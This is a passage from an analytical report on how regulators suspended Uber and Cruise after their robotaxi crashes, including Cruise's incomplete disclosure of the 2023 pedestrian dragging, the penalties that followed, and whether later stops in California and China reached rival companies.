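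The plan failed in the morning meetings for mundane reasons. Wood played the video over a poor home internet connection. At the NHTSA meeting, he stopped it after the impact to take questions and, by at least two accounts, never restarted it. The video had no sound, and the dragging appeared in one of nine small pictures on the screen. Cruise employees recalled some DMV officials looking away in shock. Several of the people giving the briefings did not know about the dragging. Cruise's chief legal officer said he still did not know about it when the DMV meeting ended.

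None of this explains why Cruise kept quiet afterward. Before the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel had called the second movement the "biggest issue," and her team had prepared an explanation that nobody gave at the meeting. After the DMV meeting, she wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved," according to Luu's transcription. Nobody at Cruise contacted either agency that day to explain the movement. Cruise sent NHTSA the video at 1:40 p.m., after the agency asked for it, but the DMV did not receive a copy until October 13.

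The DMV maintains that the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. One Cruise employee at the meeting agrees, and the agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. A forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. When Cruise brought a different video to a meeting on October 13, a DMV official reportedly asked for the nine-camera view they had already seen. That request is consistent with both Cruise's version and the DMV's, because by Luu's account the 12-second clip also had nine views. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to. It also called the dispute "beside the point," since Cruise had never told the DMV in words what happened.

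Cruise's treatment of reporters was more deliberate. When its communications staff wrote that the car had stopped completely, they did not yet know this was false. At the 6:45 a.m. meeting, senior leaders decided not to correct the public statement or release the full video, and staff kept giving reporters the false claim for hours. The head of communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press." Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician, after Cruise declined to respond to its questions. Cruise dropped the false claim a week later, when a company lawyer objected.

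NHTSA also required written reports covering events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left them largely to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the first report, which omitted it. In the second, Cruise repeated that account and stated that there were no updates. Only the third report, in early November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. GM had pressed Cruise to include this, but one of Cruise's lawyers had thought it unnecessary because the recall notice would cover it.

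### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to city officials the same afternoon, which would have been unlikely if Cruise were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. Some employees had said they were lucky that the DMV had not noticed. Quinn Emanuel took this as relief after the fact, which does not prove that they had planned to conceal it.

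The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. It also could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene, because some declined and others did not respond. It learned of the two remote operators only after Cruise's layoffs in December; one declined and the other did not reply.

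Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential. They matter most for establishing what Cruise knew on the first night, since the people not interviewed had seen the evidence and could have said whom they told. The report says that no other Cruise "employee" had looked at the remote-assistance data before Wood, but Koopman notes that a reader can easily miss that the remote operators were contractors.

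The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but disclosed almost nothing about GM's part, even though GM had pushed for the fuller report to NHTSA. He also criticizes the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. He goes further than Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with the press, concluding that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally. The decision at 6:45 a.m. supports his conclusion, because by then Cruise's leaders knew what they were leaving out.

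Luu found that parts of the report made Cruise look better than the news coverage had, and other parts made it look worse. He thinks the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal at technology companies, and that most large ones would probably have been less open. That may help explain why Cruise's staff saw so little wrong with what they were doing, but it is a weak defense for a company that needed a safety regulator's permission to operate.

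Ten months after Quinn Emanuel finished its report, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA, an admission that goes beyond the firm's findings. Federal prosecutors charged the company with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

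The two accounts are partly compatible. In its own summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise applied the finding about intent to the spoken briefings on October 3, while the charge concerned a written report. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial. But Quinn Emanuel had attributed the omissions in the written reports to misunderstood rules and poor supervision, and that explanation looks too generous given Cruise's later admission.

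### The penalties

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for crash reports that left out the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). A 2021 standing order required the reports, as it does for certain crashes involving automated driving systems. A criminal case led to another $500,000 fine in November. Cruise resolved that case through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a charge while the company meets certain conditions. The agreement runs for three years, Claims Journal (2024) reported.

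The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information from it for 15 days. It also objected to an October 24 blog post in which Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with its regulators. Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to report collisions and minimal risk maneuvers in more detail. An administrative law judge refused Cruise's request for mediation and ordered the company to seek formal approval of the offer.

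Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a May 2024 press report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The payment was small compared with Cruise's annual spending, and losing its permits did the company far more damage.

### Whether the concealment cost Cruise its permits

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" caused by the way Cruise dealt with its regulators. Koopman, who is far more critical of the car, agrees that the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

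The California DMV's order gave safety at least as much weight as disclosure. The first of its four legal grounds was that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for the public's operation, and the second was that the company had misrepresented safety information. Both applied to the deployment permit. The DMV wrote that the vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved.

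The other two grounds applied to the driverless testing permit. In its separate order on that permit, the California DMV wrote that Cruise's omission had hindered the agency's ability to judge the vehicles' safety. It also reasoned that the test cars might respond to a pedestrian as badly as the car in the crash had. The DMV therefore suspended each permit on both safety and disclosure grounds.

The DMV asked Cruise for eight things before it would return the permits, and most of them also concerned safety. Five were about the car or the company's safety procedures, including a root-cause analysis and proof that Cruise had tested its changes. Two were about the incomplete information Cruise had given the department, and the last was a copy of everything it had sent to NHTSA.

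The events before the order give more support to Quinn Emanuel's view. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted. In that time, officials told Cruise directly that it had misled them, and a political consultant working for the company heard from the governor's office that the DMV was furious about the video. The consultant's account is third-hand. But when Cruise's chief legal officer listed the DMV's concerns for a colleague on the day of the suspension, he put the car's failure to recognize a person underneath it first and the poor disclosure second.

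Cruise would probably have faced some interruption even if it had disclosed everything on October 3. NHTSA had the video that afternoon and still opened an investigation, which also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians. The recall would probably still have happened, since the fault was real and Cruise had a remedy ready by early November.

The DMV might not have suspended both permits if Cruise had explained the dragging the day after the crash. In August the DMV had settled for a smaller fleet, and its director was due at Cruise's offices that morning to discuss expanding the service. Cruise might have been able to negotiate limits on its fleet until the new software was ready. By October 24, when Vogt called the director to ask for another way to settle their differences, the DMV was no longer willing to negotiate.

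## How long Uber and Cruise were kept off the road

Uber resumed self-driving on public roads nine months after the Tempe crash, but Cruise never resumed its paid driverless service. State officials ordered only part of this time off the road, and the companies chose the rest, sometimes because they expected a regulator to turn them down.

| Company and place | Who stopped it | Start | Return | Terms |
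|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe and Scottsdale | Uber, then Arizona's governor on March 26 | March 19, 2018 | Never; Uber left Arizona in May 2018 | None |
| Uber, Pittsburgh | Uber | March 19, 2018 | July 24, 2018, driven by people; December 20, 2018, self-driving | Two employees per car, 25 mph, weekdays, daylight, good weather |
| Uber, San Francisco | Uber, which then let its permit lapse on March 31 | March 19, 2018 | March 10, 2020, self-driving | Two cars, two safety drivers in each, daylight, one district |
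| Uber, Toronto | Uber | March 19, 2018 | Still driven only by people in March 2020 | Ontario wanted to be satisfied with Uber's safety measures |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Cruise, at the DMV's request | August 2023 | Overtaken by the October suspension | Half the fleet could keep running |
| Cruise, California | California DMV | October 24, 2023 | Paid driverless service never resumed | Eight requirements, met to the DMV's satisfaction |
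| Cruise, Austin, Houston and Phoenix | Cruise | By October 27, 2023 | Paid driverless service never resumed | Repair of the driverless cars under the federal recall |

### Uber leaves Arizona

When Governor Ducey suspended Uber, the company replied that it had already "proactively suspended" self-driving in every city, according to Fox Business' *Uber to keep 'dialogue open' with Arizona after self-driving fatality*. His order had no end date, and it was unclear how the state would enforce it. Arizona did not issue permits for automated cars (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2018), so it had none to revoke, and Uber had no formal way to ask to return.

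On May 23, Uber announced that it would not return to Arizona whatever the federal investigation found, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). Arizona's suspension had been in force for eight weeks by then, but it had taken no cars off the road because Uber had parked them all before it began. The suspension may still have influenced the decision to leave. Uber said it wanted to test close to its engineers for the time being. But the Tempe center had 40 cars, 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors, by the NTSB's count, and there was little point in paying for them under an indefinite ban.

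After the Tempe crash, the suspension also meant that Uber could no longer escape objections in California or Arizona by moving its cars to the other state. It had done this in late 2016, when it started testing in San Francisco without the required permits and took the cars to Arizona after the California DMV said it would revoke their registrations. Ducey celebrated the move on Twitter and blamed California's "OVER-regulation," according to Said's *Uber Won't Renew Driverless Permit in California After Fatal Crash*.

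### Nine months in Pittsburgh

Uber stopped testing in Pittsburgh without being ordered to. In May 2018 the company said it hoped to be testing there again by the summer, and Mayor Bill Peduto complained that he had learned this from social media. He wanted the federal investigation finished before testing resumed, and he asked Uber to keep its cars to 25 mph and to alert the safety driver if a car went over the speed limit.

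Uber kept to 25 mph, but it did not wait for the NTSB's final report. Peduto probably could not enforce his demand about the investigation. In December 2018 the city was still drafting its own rules, and he had not yet issued a planned executive order on automated cars, according to CBS News' *Uber To Resume Autonomous Vehicle Testing In Pittsburgh*. By then he was defending Uber's return as safe.

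Pennsylvania's transportation department, PennDOT, had more influence, even though compliance with its policies was voluntary. Informed Infrastructure's *PennDOT Outlines Policy Action Plan for Increased Safety Oversight* describes an interim policy that PennDOT announced before publishing its July 2018 guidance. The policy asked companies to stop testing any car they knew shared hardware or software with a vehicle under NTSB investigation. Applied strictly, it would have kept Uber's Volvos from driving themselves until November 2019. PennDOT authorized them in December 2018, so it must have either dropped the condition or decided that it no longer applied to Uber's modified cars.

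On July 24, 2018, Uber employees began driving the company's Volvos by hand in Pittsburgh to collect mapping data and material for test scenarios, according to Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Returns to Pittsburgh Roads*. The cars began driving themselves again on December 20. Transport Topics' *Uber Puts First Self-Driving Car Back on the Road Since Death* reported that Uber planned to start human-driven trips in San Francisco and Toronto the same day. This report counts the Pittsburgh pause as ending in December, five months after the July return, because human driving does not test an automated driving system.

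To get PennDOT's authorization, Uber had to describe its cars and drivers and confirm that it met 12 criteria on data recording, driver training and the operation of the system. It also had to submit a safety plan. PennDOT accepted companies' voluntary reports to NHTSA as safety plans, and Uber had sent NHTSA such a report on November 2. The authorization ran through December 2019, according to Roads & Bridges.

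Sources differ on who set the limits on Uber's testing. Roads & Bridges says PennDOT's approval came with a 25 mph cap and a ban on driving at night or in wet weather. The NTSB calls the Pittsburgh testing "self-limited," which is probably more accurate. Uber put two employees in each car, and PennDOT's guidance would have let cars staffed that way go faster than 25 mph. Uber also planned to start with only a few cars near its offices, according to the Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018).

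Uber paused self-driving for 276 days without a regulator's order. The company chose when to stop, but its return depended in practice on PennDOT, because defying the agency nine months after a death would have been reckless, even if legal.

### Two years in San Francisco

Uber's absence from San Francisco was even less voluntary. Its California testing permit was due to expire on March 31, 2018, and the company did not renew it. The DMV's chief counsel wrote to Uber that any new application would have to address the investigations into the crash and might require a meeting. Uber said it had not renewed the permit because it knew the DMV would not consider an application until those investigations were over.

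Governing's *Uber Resumes Self-Driving Vehicle Tests in San Francisco* states that the DMV revoked Uber's permission after the crash, but the letter Said quotes shows that the permit expired. The distinction matters for assigning responsibility, though it made little difference to when Uber could return.

Uber had another possible motive for leaving. California required companies to report each year how often a safety driver had to take over, and Uber had not yet filed a report. The New York Times had just reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions. Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. Uber denied that the reporting requirement had affected its decision, and the DMV's letter was reason enough not to apply.

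Jim McPherson, a lawyer and industry consultant, warned that the federal investigation could easily take a year, and it took 20 months. The DMV gave Uber a new permit in February 2020, about three months after the NTSB's final report, which fits Uber's explanation for waiting. The department said Uber had met all the usual requirements for testing with a safety driver. The department also considered extra documents on the changes to Uber's safety program, according to Fox Business' *Uber self-driving cars can be tested in California*.

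Uber told Autonomous Vehicle International that it would resume testing "in the very near future" but gave no date. Two cars started on March 10, about a month after Uber got the permit. According to The Robot Report, they drove themselves only in the Richmond District, on the less crowded west side of the city, and people drove them everywhere else. CiTTi Magazine reported that these tests would last only a few weeks while Uber updated its systems.

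The return to testing took even longer in Toronto. According to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash*, Ontario's transportation ministry said in May 2018 that it would have to be satisfied with Uber's safety measures before testing resumed. Almost two years later, Uber's cars there still had people driving them at all times.

### Cruise's suspension and its own pause

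Cruise was still running a reduced fleet when the San Francisco crash happened, after an August cut that was voluntary in name only. It could still carry paying passengers in its remaining cars.

The October 24, 2023 suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in California. But the California DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with safety drivers, so the company could legally have tested cars that way in San Francisco the next day.

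By October 27, Cruise had also stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country. These made up a third of its fleet by Hull and Welch's count, and perhaps more after the August cut in San Francisco. Cruise said then that it would keep running cars with safety drivers and continue preparing to launch in 11 other cities.

The federal recall then required Cruise to install new software before its cars outside California could return to the road. But Cruise had that software by early November, so the recall alone cannot explain why the cars in Texas and Arizona stayed parked for another year. Cruise may have been cautious because of NHTSA's investigation and the risk of a second crash while it was trying to regain the DMV's approval.

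Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers only. In August 2024 it announced that its cars would be available through Uber's app from 2025, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before the service began, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Cruise's absence from the robotaxi business therefore can't be compared directly with Uber's 276 days off the road in Pittsburgh, because the business closed after more than 13 months without resuming service.

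Cruise also had more to prove than Uber did. Pennsylvania and California had to decide whether Uber could safely test an unfinished system with employees ready to take over. To restart its taxi service, Cruise had to convince the DMV that its cars were safe with nobody in the driver's seat and that the company would be honest with officials if something went wrong again.

### The cost of not knowing when a suspension will end

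There are good reasons to leave a suspension open-ended. A fixed term could end while the cars are still unsafe, or keep them off the road after they have been repaired. An open-ended suspension also lets a company return sooner, in principle, if it fixes its problems quickly. But it usually costs the company more than a fixed suspension of the same average length.

A fixed suspension lets a company keep its staff, train them in the meantime and set a relaunch date, while an open-ended one forces it to choose between paying people to wait and rebuilding its workforce later. Uber laid off its safety drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, then rehired some of them for a redesigned job and gave them new training. In May 2018 it aimed to have its cars driving themselves again that summer, but they did not do so until December 20.

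The wait was far more expensive for Cruise. It had spent $1.4 billion in 2023 by late October, or roughly $140 million a month. Some of that spending would have stopped when the cars did, and Cruise later cut a quarter of its workforce, but it still had to pay for its remaining engineers and buildings.

An open-ended suspension can also look worse to an owner the longer it goes on. Suppose the owner of a robotaxi company thinks a suspension is equally likely to last two months or ten, an average of six. If two months pass without reinstatement, the owner has to expect eight more, which is more than the original estimate. Two months into a fixed six-month suspension, only four would remain. An owner who was willing to pay for six months at the start might therefore give up partway through, even if the company had done nothing else wrong. GM did not say it reasoned this way about Cruise, but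 Cruise's suspension was open-ended, so it could have.

### Back on the road, but with fewer cars

Uber's program remained smaller than before the crash, even once it was allowed back on the road. In November 2019, 11 months after testing resumed, its cars were still driving themselves only on the one-mile Pittsburgh loop, according to the NTSB. Before the crash, Uber had tested on five routes in the Tempe area alone, and the one where Herzberg died was 11.2 miles long.

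By March 2020 Uber was operating up to 20 self-driving cars in Pittsburgh and two in San Francisco. Two years earlier it had kept 40 in Tempe and about 20 in San Francisco, not counting those in Pittsburgh and Toronto. It was therefore operating at most a little over a third as many as it had once kept in Tempe and San Francisco. The comparison is rough, because the older figures count cars in the garage and the newer ones are upper limits on cars in operation. Governing also lists Dallas, Toronto and Washington as cities where Uber had resumed testing, but according to The Robot Report, people were driving the cars in all three.

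Uber chose at least some of this reduction. In May 2018, before Pennsylvania had published its guidance, the company said it would probably come back with smaller routes and fewer cars. Uber also kept developing its technology while self-driving on public roads was suspended. Its engineers rewrote parts of the software during the nine months before December 2018, and from July they had new data from the human-driven Volvos to use in simulations and on the company's test track. Uber lost nine months of self-driving on public roads in Pittsburgh and nearly two years in San Francisco, but its technology may have fallen behind by less than that.

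## Whether the stops reached rival companies

After both American crashes, regulators stopped only the company whose car had crashed. China instead froze new permits for the whole industry after a robotaxi failure in 2026.

### Waymo's permit after the Tempe crash

California began taking applications for driverless testing on April 2, 2018, 15 days after Elaine Herzberg's death. Waymo had received the first permit by the end of October (Hawkins, 2018). Uber did not resume self-driving on public roads until seven weeks later.

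Waymo at first limited its driverless cars to Mountain View, Sunnyvale and three neighboring towns, near its own headquarters and Alphabet's. It said it would notify new communities and get the DMV's permission before expanding. The Tempe crash may have encouraged this caution, but Waymo was taking its employees out of the car for the first time in California and would probably have chosen familiar streets anyway.

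Waymo got its permit just under seven months after applications opened, so the crash could not have delayed this milestone by more than that, assuming California had not already pushed back the April date. At least some of that time must have gone into preparing and reviewing an application under a new procedure.

Pennsylvania's optional permit is the clearest example of the Tempe crash affecting other developers in 2018, but it did not require any of them to stop.

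### Waymo's permits after the Cruise crash

In October 2023, Waymo and Cruise ran the same kind of service in the same city under the same kinds of permit. A regulator that had lost confidence in driverless taxis in general could easily have stopped both.

The DMV stopped only Cruise after the 2023 crash. Its reasons, which concerned both safety and disclosure, were specific to Cruise and gave the department no basis for acting against Waymo.

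Waymo later received permission to expand its service. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, two years after Cruise's suspension. By August 2026 the DMV had also approved driverless service in more parts of Northern and Southern California. The CPUC was considering Waymo's request to update its passenger safety plan for that expansion and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai (CPUC, 2026).

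The Cruise crash did not prevent these approvals for Waymo, but it may have delayed them. A robotaxi company in California needs separate approval for its territory, its vehicles and its passenger safety plan, and a wary official could take longer over each decision without refusing any.

### New rules for every company

Rules can delay companies that no regulator has stopped, but the rules that followed the two crashes came slowly. NHTSA's 2021 order on crash reports applies to automated driving systems generally. It is only loosely connected to the Uber crash in Tempe, since it came three years later and did not require the safety reports that the NTSB had requested. Companies need staff time to file crash reports, but they can keep their cars on the road while doing so.

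California's 2026 rules are more closely connected to Cruise. The DMV opened its first draft for comment on April 25, 2025, 18 months after it suspended the company, and revised the text twice, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. It adopted the rules a year after that first draft, so companies worked under the old ones for two and a half years after the suspension.

Several of the new requirements address problems that Cruise's cars had caused on San Francisco's streets. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Companies must also report system failures and cars that get stuck, and police can send a company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. These changes had other causes besides Cruise. For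 example, the power to close off an area also carries out a separate state law, AB 1777.

The testing requirements are unlikely to cause much delay by themselves. A company with 20 test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 25 days to cover the 50,000 miles required at each stage. The new rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. Writing one could easily take longer than the driving. This burden probably falls more on newcomers than on Waymo, which was already carrying paying passengers.

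The same rules removed a barrier for truck developers, so not all of the package was a burden that Cruise imposed on the industry. California had prohibited automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The California DMV now accepts applications for them, although the vehicles need 500,000 miles of testing at each stage.

### China freezes new permits

On the evening of March 31, 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police reported no injuries and gave a system fault as the preliminary cause.

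凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report published 100 days later, gives the fullest description of the failure. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk maneuver in which they stopped where they were, including on major ring roads. Several other vehicles were in rear-end collisions as a result. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help. Baidu has not published its own explanation.

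Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that the company had suspended its service throughout Wuhan. Later in April, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews. China also stopped issuing new permits to any robotaxi company, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story, but Bloomberg's later reporting on the end of the permit freeze is consistent with it.

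The freeze stopped companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities, but it did not take rivals' existing cars off the road. Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's main competitors, both said their services were running normally, and Pony.ai said it was still preparing to launch in Changsha and Hangzhou.

The freeze may not have slowed these rivals much. In late May, Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported that both companies had added hundreds of driverless cars that year and were keeping to their expansion targets. An AI-generated summary attached to the article puts Pony.ai's fleet at more than 1,700 cars on May 24, about 250 more than two months earlier. This growth seems inconsistent with a ban on adding cars, but some of it must have come before the freeze, and some cars may already have had permits. Local officials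 may also have applied the ban loosely.

The review ended in late June, and some cities had begun issuing permits again by July 24, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to the developer Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that this permit allowed only testing and that other cities still had to complete their own safety assessments. The freeze therefore lasted about three months nationally and longer in some places.

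Baidu lost more time than its rivals. In early July most of its Wuhan cars were still parked under covers, though residents had begun posting videos of a few back on the streets, some with safety drivers. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that passengers could order rides again from August, but only in outlying districts. In one of those districts, Caidian, the app took orders but customers waited a long time without getting a car.

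China had frozen permits before without any safety failure. In 2024, people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators responded by stopping approvals for every developer, not just Apollo Go, for several months, until early 2025.

The Wuhan outage may have a longer-lasting effect through a national safety standard. The version officials completed in June 2026 requires an automated driving system to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff, which could force some companies to redesign their systems. The industry ministry had published a draft for comment in February, before the outage, so the outage did not start this process, but it may have sped it up or made the wording stricter.

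### California takes Waymo off the freeways

Waymo, which had kept its permits through both earlier crashes, had to stop part of its service twice in 2026. On May 18, its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. Three days later, the company paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami but kept running on ordinary streets there, according to Quartz (2026).

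Waymo presented the pause as its own decision. In a statement in FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the company said it was updating its software and expected to resume soon. California's DMV has since said it imposed a restriction after the May incidents. Both accounts can be true. The DMV has no authority outside California, so the pause in Phoenix and Miami must have been legally voluntary.

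In June, Waymo filed a federal recall covering 3,871 vehicles and described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. In Phoenix, the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, and an internal safety committee had suspended freeway driving there, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In some of the Bay Area cases, the software had prioritized avoiding another hazard over staying out of the construction lanes. Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July, about two months after they stopped.

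The repairs did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

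On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The restriction applied to both Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering work zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

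Waymo then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other cities where it offered them. It kept testing on freeways with employees behind the wheel and kept offering rides on surface streets. To return to California's freeways, it has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). As with Cruise, the DMV set conditions but no date. Waymo still had no return date on December 7, when *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report on the company's setbacks.

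In November, the Washington, D.C., council split 3 to 3 on a proposal to create permits for driverless testing. The tie stalled Waymo's planned launch in the city and presumably left other developers without a permit to apply for. The timing alone does not show that the freeway incidents influenced the vote.

The DMV treated Waymo much more gently than it had treated Cruise, which lost its right to run driverless cars anywhere in California. This may be because Waymo's incidents had not injured anyone and happened on one type of road, and because the DMV did not publicly accuse the company of hiding anything. Another possible reason is that the department had a milder penalty available than in 2023. The freeway ban looks like a use of its new power to limit where a company drives.

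| Event | What the authorities stopped | What happened to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Uber's testing in Arizona | No order to stop; Waymo got California's first driverless permit by the end of October |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Cruise's driverless cars in California | Waymo kept its permits |
| Baidu, March 2026 | New permits for all companies in China, for about three months | Existing services kept running; fleets reportedly still grew |
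| Waymo, May 2026 | Some freeway driving in California | The restriction followed incidents with Waymo's cars |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways | The ban applied only to Waymo's permits |

### What decides how far a stop spreads

Whether a stop reaches rival companies probably depends most on how the government issues permits. To stop every robotaxi company, the California DMV would have to find grounds against each one or write new rules, and its latest rules took a year from first draft to adoption. In China, central government agencies can tell every city to hold back permits, and they did so within a month of the Wuhan outage.

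Governments with that power don't necessarily use it after every serious crash. In December 2025, a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hello dragged a pedestrian underneath it in Zhuzhou. FintecDaily reports that the crash halted Hello's own service there. The Wuhan outage led to a far broader response, although police reported no injuries. This may be because a hundred cars blocking a large city's main roads looks like a problem with robotaxis in general, while a single crash can look like one company's mistake.

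Extending a stop to other companies also makes sense if their cars might have the same fault. Pennsylvania used roughly this test in 2018, when it asked companies to park any car that shared hardware or software with one under federal investigation. The fault in Cruise's car was specific to its software, but a lost connection could affect any company whose cars rely on remote computers or staff. Waymo had a related failure in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and its cars stopped in the road. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) called an earlier Waymo outage in the city similar to Wuhan's but less dramatic.

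This gives China's industry-wide review a reasonable basis but does not fully explain the freeze. Officials left Pony.ai's and WeRide's cars on the road, which would have been strange if they had thought those cars were likely to fail in the same way. The freeze is easier to understand as a way to keep the risk from growing while cities carried out their checks.

Shared software better explains why Waymo stopped in places where no regulator had told it to. Its June recall covered thousands of vehicles, probably almost its whole fleet, so a weakness found near Burlingame was likely to exist in Phoenix and Miami too. Waymo also had a commercial reason to stop, since a serious crash in another state during the California ban would have been much harder to defend.

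A company's lack of candor can help or hurt its rivals. Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging probably protected Waymo, because it gave the DMV a reason to act that applied only to Cruise. Baidu's silence may have hurt its competitors. Without a published cause, neither they nor the public could show that the fault was Baidu's alone, although Baidu may have explained the cause to the authorities privately.

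Regulators may see less need to stop every company when a rival has a good record, as Waymo did in San Francisco in 2023, but there is little direct evidence that the DMV reasoned that way. In China, the freeze applied to Pony.ai and WeRide even though their service was uninterrupted.

Waymo's cars also came off the freeways despite the company's safety record. Waymo says its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that such totals are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. The totals are also of little use for judging how the cars handle construction zones, the problem the DMV wanted Waymo to fix.

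## What company accounts show about closures and mergers

Uber and GM both gave up their programs mainly to save money, and both had been spending heavily on them before the crashes. The Tempe crash probably played a small part in Uber's decision, which came 33 months later. The San Francisco crash probably mattered more to GM, which gave up its program 14 months after the crash and spent most of that time reconsidering its strategy.

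### Uber's spending after the Tempe crash

Uber's research and development spending on its self-driving unit rose from $230 million in 2016 to $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, the year of the crash, according to Carrier Management (2019), which took the figures from the filing Uber made before going public. These totals include other technology projects, such as flying cars, but Uber was also hiring more engineers and researchers in 2018.

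The loss on the same group of projects, before interest, taxes, depreciation and share-based pay, hardly changed. It was $543 million in 2017, $537 million in 2018 and $499 million in 2019. All of the improvement in 2019 came from $42 million that Toyota paid Uber under a three-year collaboration agreement, without which the loss would have been $541 million.

Uber also planned to keep developing self-driving cars. It had built more than 250 and expected to increase its investment, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). In 2019 it bought 593 acres in Pennsylvania, mainly for a test track. But it had become more cautious about how soon the technology would pay off. Co-founder Travis Kalanick had once called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, but in its 2019 filing Uber predicted a long period in which human drivers and automated cars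 would share the work. The crash and slow technical progress may have contributed to this caution.

The time off the road was still expensive. If Uber spent its 2018 research budget evenly over the year, it spent about $345 million during the 276 days when none of its cars drove themselves on public roads. Not all of that money was wasted, because engineers kept rewriting the software and some of it went to other projects, but the figure gives a sense of what a nine-month stop can cost a company that keeps its staff.

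### New money a year after the death

In 2019, outside investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving business. Uber (2020) recorded the money in its annual results as proceeds from preferred units in a subsidiary. The Robot Report gives the business's mid-2019 valuation as $7.25 billion. If that figure included the investors' money, they got roughly 14% of the business.

The Tempe crash does not seem to have ended Uber's self-driving program. Investors knew about Herzberg's death and could see that Uber had returned to the road with far fewer cars, but they still valued the unit at several billion dollars. Toyota, a large carmaker, was also still willing to work with Uber.

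The investment shows that the unit could still raise money after the crash. The crash may still have done financial damage, since the unit might have attracted more money or better terms if it had kept its full test program running.

### Why Uber sold in 2020

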